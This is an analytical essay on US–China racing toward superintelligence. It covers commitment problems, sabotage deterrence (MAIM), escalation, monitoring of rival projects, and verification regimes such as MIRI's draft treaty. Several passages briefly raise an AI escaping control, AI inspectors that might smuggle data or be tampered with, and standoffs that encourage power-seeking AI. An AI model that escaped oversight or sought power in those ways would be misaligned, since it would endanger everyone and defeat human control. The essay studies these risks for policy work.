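Supporters of a lead can reply that China will bargain seriously only if it knows it cannot win. Anthropic thinks the prospects for safety talks are best when the United States has a large advantage, and calls a lead a prerequisite for good terms with authoritarian states. This is the strongest argument for racing first, and it matches the fifth row of the table of offers, where a rival far behind accepts at 0.40. But it holds only if China stays passive while the lead grows and expects no more harm from a broken promise than before. Aschenbrenner would also make China an offer only once the United States has clearly won, and that moment may never come if, as Anthropic says, this is an "ongoing contest" without a finish line.

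A leader could instead give up something early that it cannot take back. Fearon notes that a rising state may have reason to limit its new strength or transfer some of it, because this can prevent an attack. In classical European diplomacy, a state that gained territory sometimes let its rivals make compensating gains. *Sharing the AI Windfall* similarly distinguishes benefit-sharing from "power-sharing", in which the US government would give other states technology, security capabilities or rights of control over its most advanced models. It suggests that power-sharing might win agreements that ordinary benefits could not, such as one for China to stop its most advanced AI work.

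The formula shows why money would not be enough. If the leader in the original example paid half of B in advance, the rival would keep those 5 points even after a betrayal, so its loss would fall from 90 to 85 and the required q only from 0.70 to about 0.68. A concession that halved the rival's loss by helping it stay independent would lower the required q to 0.45, but it would also give away much of the advantage that Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have.

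Small steps might make this easier to accept. In a footnote about disputed territory, Fearon explains that the commitment problem leads to war only if even the smallest possible transfer sharply changes the military balance. If the two sides can trade in smaller pieces, they can keep adjusting. For example, the United States could release chips to China in batches as China closed parts of its program, and neither would lose much if the other stopped. This would work best before an intelligence explosion, when the balance is less likely to change too much in a single step.

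Allies could also make a promise more believable if they could stop the United States from breaking it, as they might with the votes and kill switches in MacAskill's plan. Suppose China thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the United States will try to break the promise. Then q is 0.5, below the 0.7 China needs to accept. If the allies would block half of such attempts, q rises to 0.75 and China can accept, but if they would block only one in ten, q is 0.55 and it should still refuse. China would therefore want to know whether Britain or Japan would really use its powers to protect China, when both might gain from an American advantage. A country outside the American alliances might be more convincing in that role.

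*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) suggests that the United States try to show it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. The paper points out that this could be worthwhile even if AI never makes such a threat possible, because a rival that believed in the threat might still take extreme action. The LessWrong post proposes two technical ways to make promises more credible. Much better lie detection could show whether leaders meant to keep the treaties they signed, though it could not show what their successors would do. Developers could also train a superintelligence to refuse to help its own country disempower others. China would then need some way to check that the refusal was genuine and that the United States had not trained a second system that would help.

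## The argument that a crash program provokes preventive sabotage

A rival that does not trust American promises could try to stop the American project instead of negotiating over it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that tries to build superintelligence first will provoke others to disable its project, and that fear of this response will discourage states from trying. But the threat of sabotage could be real and still fail to deter a state, in which case a crash program would go ahead and come under attack.

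### Why a rival would not wait

If Chinese leaders learned that the United States was close to superintelligence, they would not need to judge how good American engineers are at controlling AI, because the project would threaten China whether or not they succeeded. The United States might be able to defeat even China's nuclear forces if it kept control of the system, and a system that escaped control would endanger everyone, including China.

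These two cases leave out some better outcomes for China. The United States might keep control and also keep its promises, or China might stay so close behind that neither country could dominate the other. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) do not think a rival would count on either. They say a country such as Russia would not be reassured if the United States said its superintelligence was only for peaceful purposes. They also think a fully automated research program could turn a lead of months into one that nobody could close.

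The rival must also be able to find the project and damage it. The project's energy use would reveal it. Hendrycks and Khoja say that its datacenters would be too large and too hot to bury easily, that security at most laboratories is lax, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. The builder could fix some of these weaknesses, but that would take time and money it needs for the race. Hendrycks and Khoja expect rivals to sabotage the project because they have both the motive and the means.

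A rival would have to act before the project finished, which makes MAIM different from nuclear deterrence. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the two with a formula for the smallest prize, V, that would justify a nuclear first strike:

V = (I + (1 − π)L)/π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be used, L is the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I is a fixed cost of attacking. With L = 100 and I = 5, a strike that is 90 percent likely to work is worthwhile if the prize is at least about 17. If the strike is only 10 percent likely to work, the prize must be at least 950. A secure nuclear arsenal therefore deters attack even if its owner never fires first. The loser of a race to AGI has no such deterrent, because the paper assumes that the winner dominates it completely. If the winner instead loses control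 of its AI, both countries suffer the catastrophe.

Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate from December 2025, breaks the argument into three claims and estimates how likely each is if the ones before it are true:

- China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless (70 percent).
- China will respond with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60 percent).
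- The United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60 percent).

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 percent. A commenter under the review preferred 90, 95 and 70 percent, which gives about 60 percent. Most of the difference comes from the second claim, where the commenter counted any campaign of milder sabotage, even if it didn't cause a six-month delay. The commenter put the chance of direct strikes at only 20 percent.

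### The outcome tree and the Commission's plan

Hendrycks and colleagues draw a tree of possible outcomes for an American Manhattan Project to build superintelligence. It branches on whether the project outpaces China, whether China disables the project ("maims" it, in their terms), whether the United States keeps control of the intelligence recursion, and whether the recursion produces superintelligence or a decisive new weapon.

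In one scenario that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, the US project outpaces China, escapes sabotage and stays under control, but produces neither superintelligence nor a superweapon. The balance of power hardly changes, yet China still treats the attempt as a severe escalation. The United States would thus suffer diplomatically for trying to dominate even if it gained nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues call extreme escalation the typical outcome of such a project, and the death of everyone the worst they can foresee.

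The tree also shows that the project succeeds only if all four steps go well. If each step had, for illustration, a 70 percent chance of going well, the United States would achieve its aim only 24 percent of the time. A supporter of the program could reply that some of the other branches are harmless, or that staying out of the race also has bad outcomes, which the tree does not compare with the project's.

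Hendrycks and colleagues present the project in the tree as the US–China Commission's idea, but they add several details of their own.

| | Hendrycks and colleagues' description | The Commission's text |
|---|---|---|
| **What it builds** | Superintelligence | AGI |
| **Where** | A compound in the desert | No site |
| **How** | The Defense Production Act channels chips to the compound | A DX rating, based on the same Act, and multiyear contracts with companies |
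| **Why** | To gain a strategic monopoly | To race to and acquire AGI, and for "U.S. AGI leadership" |

The first addition is partly fair, because the Commission says its AGI would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The compound and the monopoly are harder to justify. A program that spread contracts among several cloud companies would have no single site to watch or attack, and its computers would also serve ordinary customers. China would find it harder to tell when a commercial boom had become a bid for dominance. But the Commission gave China no reason to assume the program would take this milder form.

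### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange a rival's options on an escalation ladder. It starts with spying and covert sabotage, then rises through open cyberattacks and physical attacks on datacenters to wider hostilities that threaten things unrelated to AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which also opposes a race, notes that they treat physical attacks as a last resort. In a Q&A, Hendrycks and colleagues deny advocating attacks at all.

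The ladder gives the builder several chances to stop before the conflict becomes a war, and it lets the attacker find out whether a mild measure is enough. But each attempt would also show the builder a weakness to repair, so an attacker that escalated slowly might find the later steps harder.

Theft can serve some of the same purposes. A comment under Wildeford and Delaney, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, apparently by one of the paper's authors, calls stealing model weights "arguably a type of maiming attack" because it narrows the gap between the two countries. This stretches the idea considerably, since theft leaves the American project running and gives China a powerful system too. It might reduce the danger of domination but increase the danger that somebody loses control.

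### When sabotage pays and when it deters

A rival considering an attack can compare two amounts. Let s be the chance that the attack succeeds, D the loss the rival expects if the project finishes, and C the cost of retaliation. Sabotage pays if

s × D > C

If D is 50 and C is 15, an attack with a 40 percent chance of success has an expected benefit of 20, which is more than C, so the rival gains by attacking. At 20 percent, the expected benefit is only 10, and the rival does better not to attack. The rival is indifferent at 30 percent. These numbers are invented, and so are those in the table below, which changes one or two of the values at a time.

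| Situation | s | D | C | s × D | Does sabotage pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile project | 0.4 | 50 | 15 | 20 | Yes |
| Well-protected project | 0.2 | 50 | 15 | 10 | No |
| Well-protected project, but the attack is hard to trace | 0.2 | 50 | 2 | 10 | Yes |
| Fragile project, but retaliation is likely to mean war | 0.4 | 50 | 40 | 20 | No |
| Well-protected project, but the rival cannot catch up | 0.2 | 100 | 15 | 20 | Yes |

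The third row suggests that covert sabotage could be common even if open attacks never happen, because a deniable attack can be worth trying when it will probably fail. The last row fits Russia better than China. Delaney points out that Russia cannot otherwise compete in AI, so it may have more reason to attack.

A smaller D would make every kind of attack less attractive. In the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even from a superintelligence. If such countermeasures halved D to 25, an attack would need a success rate above 60 percent. But the rival acts on what it believes about D. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that even an unjustified fear of being disarmed could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

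The formula shows when a rival would attack, but not whether the threat would stop anyone from building superintelligence. Suppose the builder gains G if the project survives and must spend K on it in any case. If the builder expects the rival to attack, it should still go ahead when

(1 − s) × G > K

With G = 100 and K = 20, building is worthwhile unless sabotage is at least 80 percent likely to succeed. The rival, with D = 50 and C = 15, attacks whenever the chance of success is above 30 percent. Between 30 and 80 percent, the builder builds and the rival attacks. The crash program would then provoke sabotage, as Hendrycks and colleagues predict, but the threat of sabotage would not deter the builder.

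Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND made a similar objection in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), arguing that a state that gives up its program loses about as much as one whose program is sabotaged, so it might as well continue. War games provide a little evidence for this. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reports that in two tabletop exercises the American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret. Both sides continued more slowly, and Abecassis had not yet seen sabotage stop AI development. He calls this a limited sample, and players in a game do not face the consequences of a real war.

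Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM could be useful even if it did not stop a determined builder. The threat would force the builder to spend more on protection and might steer it away from the riskiest methods. A builder that ignored repeated warnings would also reveal its intentions. They do not think a state would continue no matter what, because it would expect its rival to keep climbing the ladder. The builder would then lose much more than K in the formula. This reply defends the case for deterrence, but only by relying on the upper steps of the ladder, where the danger of war is greatest.

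### Red lines

A threat works best when the other side knows what will trigger it. A nuclear launch is easy to recognize, but Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States could approach superintelligence in many small steps, none of which would clearly justify an attack.

Hendrycks would draw the line at fully automated AI research, the intelligence recursion. He thinks it would take months and that a rival could detect and disrupt it. MIRI objects that this is the latest possible moment to respond, and that a recursion might be too fast for anyone to identify in time. An earlier line would be hard to draw because AI models improve at many things at once. A company that trains a better programming model will probably also get a better AI researcher, whether or not it wants one. Developers can also keep improving a model's abilities after training.

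The recursion line seems sharper than the critics imply, but also harder to use. If AI did half of all research work almost instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go twice as fast. At 80 percent it would go five times as fast, at 90 percent ten times and at 99 percent a hundred times. Most of the acceleration would come as automation neared completion. A rival outside the laboratory would need to tell 80 percent automation from 95 percent just when each month mattered most.

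Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that red lines need not be precise. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tested this by taking down the US power grid. Many laws use vague words such as "reasonable" and still restrain people. Delaney adds that Russia does not know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would shoot.

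These are good examples of vague lines that deter, but each forbids something both sides would notice. Governments might argue about how serious a blackout or an aircraft in foreign airspace was, whereas with automated research they might disagree about whether anything had happened. Hendrycks and Khoja want regular talks between governments to make the lines clearer over time, and they accept that "AGI" means too little to serve as the threshold for a threat. This should worry supporters of the Commission's proposal, because a program that announces AGI as its goal alarms a rival without giving it a way to tell how close the danger is.

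MIRI would move the line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large datacenters. Both are easier to monitor than a model's capabilities. But this would forgo some of the benefits of advanced AI, and today's largest companies might already be over the line.

### Seeing what the rival is doing

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary by Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers, argues that the United States and China cannot watch each other's progress well enough for MAIM to work. Spies and satellites can count chips and datacenters, but progress also comes from new algorithms and designs. DeepSeek used much less computing power than American companies to build R1, and senior officials from two administrations said they were surprised when it was released in January 2025. Progress may also come in sudden jumps and at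 many laboratories at once.

A state that saw its rival stockpiling chips for a national cloud service might attack, even though the project threatened nobody. It might also overlook a new design and do nothing until its rival had won.

The sabotage formula can account for an attacker's doubt about whether the project is dangerous. If r is the chance that it is, an attack is worthwhile only when r × s × D is greater than C. In the original example, with s at 0.4, D at 50 and C at 15, the attacker must be more than 75 percent sure. A cautious government would therefore wait for better evidence. But if it believed its chance of success was falling as the project improved its defenses, it might prefer to attack now on weaker evidence.

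Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They add that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave a rival time to respond. Both points are reasonable, but the first only answers the charge that MAIM creates the danger. It does not show that two governments that can barely see each other's AI projects will reach a stable standoff.

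Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. MIRI calls this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish dangerous AI work it cannot see, and it could not see that work until the threat had won it inspections. The state could instead threaten something unrelated to dangerous AI until it got inspections, but governments usually resist such blackmail.

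China can probably watch American laboratories more easily than the United States can watch Chinese ones. AI Frontiers cites the weak security of American companies and the Chinese state's greater freedom to watch its own people, although many Chinese companies publish their models. If the security measures that Harris and Harris propose closed this gap, the project would lose fewer secrets, but Chinese leaders would know less about it and might assume the worst.

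### Hidden and hardened computing

The builder could make sabotage harder by spreading its computers over many sites, putting them underground or protecting them better against hackers. Wildeford and Delaney think these measures might one day let a government develop AGI in relative secrecy.

Cheaper training would be easier to hide. The commenter who gave the higher estimate under Delaney's review assumes that the cost of reaching a given level of AI falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $4 million in five years, and a government could do it at a small secret site. The largest run would still need a giant datacenter, but a rival could no longer assume that only the largest run was dangerous.

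Hendrycks and Khoja answer that protection is slow and expensive, and that a builder that pays for it will fall behind. Their argument is more convincing for the next few years than for the long term. It is also less convincing for a program backed by Congress than for a private company, because the government could treat protection as a military expense. Delaney suggests that sabotage could work even against a well-protected project if a rival claimed to have tampered with the project's models. The builder might then hesitate to trust its own AI with military tasks, even if the claim were false.

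Blocking the milder attacks could make the standoff more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattacks, a rival could threaten only missile strikes. A government that wanted to stop the project would then have to choose between accepting it and starting a war.

Supporters and critics of MAIM therefore give opposite advice for a crash program. Hendrycks and colleagues want datacenters in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and want states to keep their projects vulnerable to one another. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, so that a rival would gain little by attacking it. The paper takes this idea from the Cold War, when secure weapons stabilized the nuclear rivalry.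 Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also recommends resilience, combined with a formal American promise not to attack other countries' AI projects.

Resilience probably works well if nobody is about to gain a decisive advantage, because an attack then achieves little and neither country needs to fear the other's defenses. But if China believed that a protected American project would soon be able to disarm it, the protection would only mean that China had to act sooner. A nuclear missile in a secure silo protects its owner without getting better at destroying the enemy's missiles, whereas a protected AI project would keep improving.

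### Recovery after an attack

Sabotage may delay a project only briefly. MIRI points out that developers track a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier copy if something goes wrong. Physical damage might also be limited. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. An attack on AI hardware might do no better, because the hardware is more varied and has many owners. Operators could also switch off their machines when they noticed the attack.

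If the project recovers, a successful attack prevents only part of the loss. If the delay prevents a quarter of the loss, D × s in the original example falls from 20 to 5, well below the harm from retaliation. Repeated attacks could add to the delay, but the rival would risk retaliation each time.

Hendrycks and Khoja do not reply to this objection directly. Their best answer is probably that powerful states could delay replacement hardware for months or years, since only a few companies make it. They also say that MAIM only needs to delay superintelligence until states can agree on something more stable.

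How much China would gain by delaying the US program through sabotage depends on how close the race is. With Chinese models three to seven months behind, a six-month delay might let China catch up. The two countries would then reach superintelligence at about the same time, and perhaps neither could dominate the other. A country two years behind would still be 18 months behind after the same delay. A larger American lead would give China a stronger motive for sabotage but make a single act less useful, which could push China toward more destructive attacks.

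A delay also does not by itself prevent a loss of control. The builder might use the time to improve its safety methods, but it might also rush to make up the lost time. Delaney thinks China would probably accept limits on its own AI if it feared superintelligence enough to attack an American project. If China kept racing while sabotaging the American project, Washington would conclude that China only wanted to win.

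### Escalation to war

The most serious objection is that an attempt at limited sabotage would start a war between nuclear powers. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues doubt that China or the United States could disable hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. If so, a threat to stop the whole program by force would not be credible. They also worry that one country could finish building AGI before its rival struck and then prevent the attack. Each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

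Even a cyberattack might be too dangerous. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same kind of threat as evidence that vague red lines can deter. If the threat deters other countries from attacking American infrastructure, it should also make them hesitate to attack a datacenter or the power supply it shares with a city. A missile strike would be more dangerous, and Delaney adds that the United States apparently could not tell in advance whether a long-range Chinese missile carried a conventional or a nuclear warhead.

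Hendrycks and Khoja agree that war is a danger but blame the race for it. In their view, a state that seeks complete dominance is the aggressor, and a rival that threatens its project is defending itself. They think governments will come to accept this view, as they came to accept mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. An escalation ladder agreed in advance would then be safer than improvised attacks. Without such a ladder, they warn, a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might go straight to preventive war.

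A race to build AGI would be dangerous even without mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), but that does not make it safe to adopt the threat of sabotage as policy. Once a government has announced that it will attack if a rival's program reaches a certain point, its leaders may feel obliged to do so even when the evidence is poor. The rival has a motive to test their resolve or to hide its work. Russia and China might also judge the same act differently, so a warning that satisfied one could alarm the other.

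The argument from self-defense would also be hard to apply. An American project might really be for medicine and cybersecurity, or its leaders might say so while planning to dominate China. Wildeford and Delaney point out that governments now regard training AI as normal and missile strikes on datacenters as outrageous. A country that struck first would have to convince the world that the datacenter was a greater threat than the strike, using evidence it had probably obtained by spying and might not want to publish.

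The state that is ahead might also attack. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether AGI could tempt states to fight to secure its advantages as well as to deny them to others. Harris and Harris want the American project to disrupt its rivals' work from the first day. China might then retaliate for an American attack on its project, and each side would say the other had started the conflict.

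Mazarr thinks all this assumes too sudden a change. He expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly, through many small advances in different fields, and to need years of testing and manufacturing before it gives anyone a large military advantage. In that case, no single moment would justify a war. If he is wrong about the speed, however, his promise of restraint would have the same commitment problem as any other, and China might not believe it.

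### Why there has been no known attack

As of December 2026, no government was publicly known to have attacked a rival's AI project to keep it from reaching superintelligence. Iran's attack on Amazon's datacenters in March 2026 showed that a state will hit commercial datacenters during a conflict, but it is not evidence that a state will start a conflict to stop an AI project.

The lack of known attacks has several possible explanations. The trigger for sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues expect may not have occurred yet. The United States had not begun a crash program, and nobody was publicly known to have handed AI research over entirely to machines. China was also close enough to the frontier that it may have preferred copying American advances to destroying them. Covert sabotage could also have happened without becoming public, since a company might mistake it for a technical fault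 or prefer not to report it.

Governments may also not think about AI the way the theory requires. Mazarr finds that American officials expect to stay ahead, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts expect a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Another commenter on Delaney's review doubts that senior Chinese leaders would become sure enough of the danger to risk a war, partly because the heads of Chinese technology companies could always assure them that China was only slightly behind. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks. That is probably true, but persuading a president to approve an attack would be much harder.

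On a rough calculation, the absence of attacks should change few minds. Delaney gives the theory a 25 percent chance of being right. Assuming a 10 percent chance of a publicly known attack by now if the theory is right, and no chance if it is wrong, seeing no attack lowers the 25 percent only to about 23 percent. If the theory had implied a 50 percent chance of a known attack by now, the figure would fall to about 14 percent.

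The absence of known threats is better evidence against the claim that MAIM already exists, because a threat deters only people who have heard it, while a saboteur can benefit from secrecy. In April 2025 MIRI asked why there were no visible threats against rival AI projects, apart from measures such as export controls. Governments may have exchanged warnings in private, or may assume that everyone understands the risk. But if American officials have never heard that a crash program could lead to an attack, fear of an attack cannot have kept them from starting the program.

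## From a sabotage standoff to joint supervision

Even if threats of sabotage held back a crash program, governments would still have to decide what to do about AI afterwards. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the end of the standoff in one sentence of their conclusion. During a period of economic growth and détente, states could begin a "slow, multilaterally supervised intelligence recursion" and gradually develop superintelligence, tolerating little risk and negotiating how to share the benefits. This is the plan's only transition to joint supervision, and the steps toward it are scattered through an earlier chapter.

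### The steps out of the standoff

The fear of being attacked by mistake motivates the first step. A rival that cannot tell a datacenter pursuing superintelligence from one serving ordinary customers might disable the wrong one, so the owner of a harmless datacenter benefits from showing what it is used for. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which states flew unarmed aircraft over each other's territory to show that neither was hiding missile deployments.

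Inspections would then make states less dependent on spying. Human inspectors might learn or leak secrets, so Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI inspectors, an idea they call speculative. The AI would read a facility's code and commands on site and report only whether the facility was creating a new destabilizing model. The owner would have to trust the AI not to smuggle anything out, and the rival would have to trust that the owner had not tampered with the AI.

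After that come joint off-switches, which would replace sabotage with an agreed way of stopping a project. The paper's measures fit into a small grid:

| | One state acting alone | States acting together |
|---|---|---|
| **Finding out what a project is doing** | Espionage | Verification |
| **Stopping it** | Sabotage | Joint off-switches |

The step from these measures to détente is the least certain. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that leaders enriched by AI will see more to gain from economic interdependence. That could happen, but extensive trade between Britain and Germany did not prevent them from going to war in 1914.

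The supervised recursion would also have to meet a very strict safety standard. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton put the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues want the risk from AI kept near that level. Compton's colleagues could calculate the danger from known physics, but nobody can yet estimate the chance of losing control of an AI so precisely, so a supervising body that took the standard literally might never let the recursion start.

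Supervision would also be slow. Suppose an AI could design its successor in a week, and inspectors needed nine weeks to examine each new system. Each generation would then take ten weeks, and an unsupervised project could move ten times as fast. The arrangement would therefore work only if the supervisors were confident that nobody was running such a project.

### What the plan leaves open

Hendrycks and colleagues do not say who would sit on the supervising body. The United States and China are obvious members, but Russia is a harder case, since leaving it out would preserve its motive for sabotage.

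They don't suggest a voting rule either, though their theory implies a minimum requirement for one. Any state that can disable the project already has a crude veto, and it might return to sabotage if the other members outvoted it on a question of survival. Giving each such state a formal veto would avoid this, but any of them could then hold up the project to demand a larger share of the benefits.

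The off-switches raise the same problem. If either government could use one alone, it could shut down its rival's AI at the start of a war. If both had to agree, a government determined to continue could block the shutdown.

If one country hosted all the computers, it could send in soldiers and keep the superintelligence for itself. If the United States and China each hosted half, either might copy the weights and leave, and the race would resume from a more dangerous point. It is also unclear whether the paper describes one shared project or several national projects under common supervision. It treats an international consortium as a variant of the "monopoly strategy" it rejects, and prefers the International Atomic Energy Agency to the Baruch Plan as a model. That suggests separate projects with inspectors, but superintelligence would be far harder than uranium to contain within an inspected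 site.

Finally, nothing specific triggers the shift from standoff to joint supervision. Prosperity is supposed to bring détente, but much of that prosperity would come from better AI, which also alarms rivals. In their later essay, Hendrycks and Khoja describe a more modest goal, "a more verifiably stable deterrence regime", which they hope to reach after some years. States could reach it without ever attempting a joint recursion.

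### Can the threat of sabotage produce inspections?

Hendrycks and colleagues call a voluntary moratorium toothless because nobody could verify it. But their own way out of the standoff also depends on verification, and probably on more of it. Inspectors of a supervised recursion would have to let the most dangerous work continue and judge whether each new system was safe, whereas a moratorium would only require them to confirm that no forbidden work was going on.

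Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states will not adopt verification "without a strong cause", which the threat of sabotage would supply. On this view, the paper is consistent in rejecting a moratorium that relies on goodwill while accepting limits that states can check and enforce.

A simple calculation shows when the reply works. Let a be the chance of an attack without inspections, b the chance with them, L the loss from an attack and I the cost of being inspected, including leaked secrets. The owner of a project should accept inspections if

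(a − b) × L > I

The table uses invented figures, with L at 100 and I at 10.

| Project | a | b | (a − b) × L | Accept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, and in real danger of attack | 30% | 5% | 25 | Yes |
| Harmless, and in little danger | 5% | 1% | 4 | No |
| Harmless, but inspections reveal its weak points | 30% | 25% | 5 | No |
| Secretly close to superintelligence | 30% | 80% | −50 | No |

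The threat creates an incentive in the first row. The second row is closer to the situation in December 2026, when no government was publicly known to have threatened such an attack. In the last three rows, the owner refuses for different reasons, so a rival could not treat refusal as proof of a dangerous project.

A supporter of a treaty could also use the same reply to argue that if the threat of sabotage can make states accept inspections, it can make them accept a moratorium with inspections. The main disagreement is then whether governments should agree on rules before they start making threats.

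Waiting for threats to work has another drawback. *Against racing to AGI* argues that states in a long standoff would want AI that strongly favors their own side while policing rivals. If this encouraged the AI to seek power, the standoff would postpone superintelligence but make a loss of control more likely.

### What inspectors would have to check

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), shows how much work verification would involve. It starts with an inventory of chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) and move it to a declared site. The country would give inspectors a register of the chips, with serial numbers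 where available, and update it every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval. Broken chips would count until inspectors certified their destruction.

Declarations alone would not be enough, because each country would assume that the other was hiding chips. Intelligence agencies and police would therefore search for undeclared chips using sales records, electricity consumption and whistleblowers. Hendrycks and colleagues add that a software update could let chips estimate their position from signal delays to within tens or hundreds of kilometers, which would usually be precise enough to identify the country but not the building.

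Inspectors would then need access to the declared sites. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster from an international airport within 12 hours. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips, since remote checks are not yet reliable enough.

The hardest part is checking what the chips are computing. MIRI's draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, requires approval for those above 10²² and does not restrict smaller ones. MacAskill would allow runs up to 10²⁷ outside his joint project, a thousand times MIRI's limit. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second at the precision the draft uses, so an undeclared cluster of 16 running at full speed would take about a week to reach 10²² and two years to reach 10²⁴. But a hundred such clusters working together could complete a banned run in about a week, so the draft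 treats chips with fast network links as one cluster.

Better algorithms would steadily weaken this limit. If the computation needed for a given level of ability kept falling by two-thirds a year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, a small cluster could soon match a run that is banned today:

| Years from now | Operations needed to match a 10²⁴ run today | Time on 16 H100s at full speed |
|---|---|---|
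| 0 | 1 × 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 12 weeks |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |

For this reason, the draft would also ban some AI research. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, so governments could interview them and reward whistleblowers. The ban would seriously restrict science, and a new idea is much easier to hide than a datacenter. Governments would also learn less from interviews once AI systems did most of the research.

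### How ready the methods are

| Method | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and electricity records | Where the largest datacenters are | Usable now |
| Registers and physical counts | How many declared chips a country has | Possible now, but hidden chips are a problem |
| Location checks in chips | Roughly where a chip is | Possible through software updates, according to Hendrycks and colleagues |
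| Limits on links between chips | Whether a site could do large training runs | Probably possible with existing technology, but with many drawbacks |
| Secure monitoring of what chips compute | Whether a site is training a new model | At least two years of development |
| AI inspectors | Whether secret work breaks the rules | Speculative |

The estimates for limits on links and secure monitoring come from another MIRI paper, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Chips usually need to exchange far more data to train a large model than to run a finished one, so slower links could block training while still allowing finished models to run. But developers are learning to spread training over many sites, which makes such limits less reliable. The two-year estimate dates from June 2025, so by that estimate even a project begun that month would finish in mid-2027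 at the earliest.

Chips could also enforce rules themselves. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares agreements in which secure hardware only reports what a chip is doing with agreements in which it blocks forbidden work. A state could more easily break out of an agreement that relied on reporting. But a country that found a secret way to defeat the blocking could keep working while its rivals' chips remained restricted. The paper concludes that reporting would probably make an agreement fairly stable, because a state that broke it would have trouble building a large lead before others responded.

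That conclusion depends on how suddenly AI improves. If a party breaking the agreement could gain a decisive lead in a few weeks, the others might detect the breach too late. If gaining that lead took a year, they could restart their own programs or use sanctions, so even imperfect verification would be valuable.

### MIRI's treaty-first route

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a paper by MIRI researchers, describes four scenarios. In one, a US national project races to build advanced AI and then establishes unilateral control over AI development worldwide. In another, threats of sabotage slow development. In a third, today's light regulation continues. Barnett and Scher prefer the fourth, in which countries build the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI work and later agree to a halt.

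Scher and colleagues' draft is what such a halt might look like. It answers most of the questions that Hendrycks and colleagues leave open:

| | Hendrycks and colleagues | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Who governs** | Several unnamed states | An Executive Council of the United States and China, which could add members |
| **How they decide** | Not stated | By consensus, with a veto for each member |
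| **Where the computers are** | Remote sites, with no host named for joint work | Declared sites in each country, open to inspectors |
| **When the rules begin** | As the standoff allows | When the agreement takes effect |
| **What happens to superintelligence** | Slow development under supervision | A halt, potentially for decades |

Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be present and give written approval before any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. Other countries would follow the rules without a vote, unless they joined the Council. The group of voting countries would be even narrower than in MacAskill's project, where Britain and Japan would have votes from the start, but it would include China, the one rival whose cooperation both routes need. Taiwan would not sign, but could declare itself bound and accept inspections, as it already does for its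 nuclear facilities.

The vetoes make the halt difficult to lift, as MIRI intends, but they could also make it hard to maintain. If a new algorithm made smaller training runs dangerous, the head of the technical body could lower the limits immediately. The change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it, so either the American or the Chinese president could restore the old limits by withholding approval.

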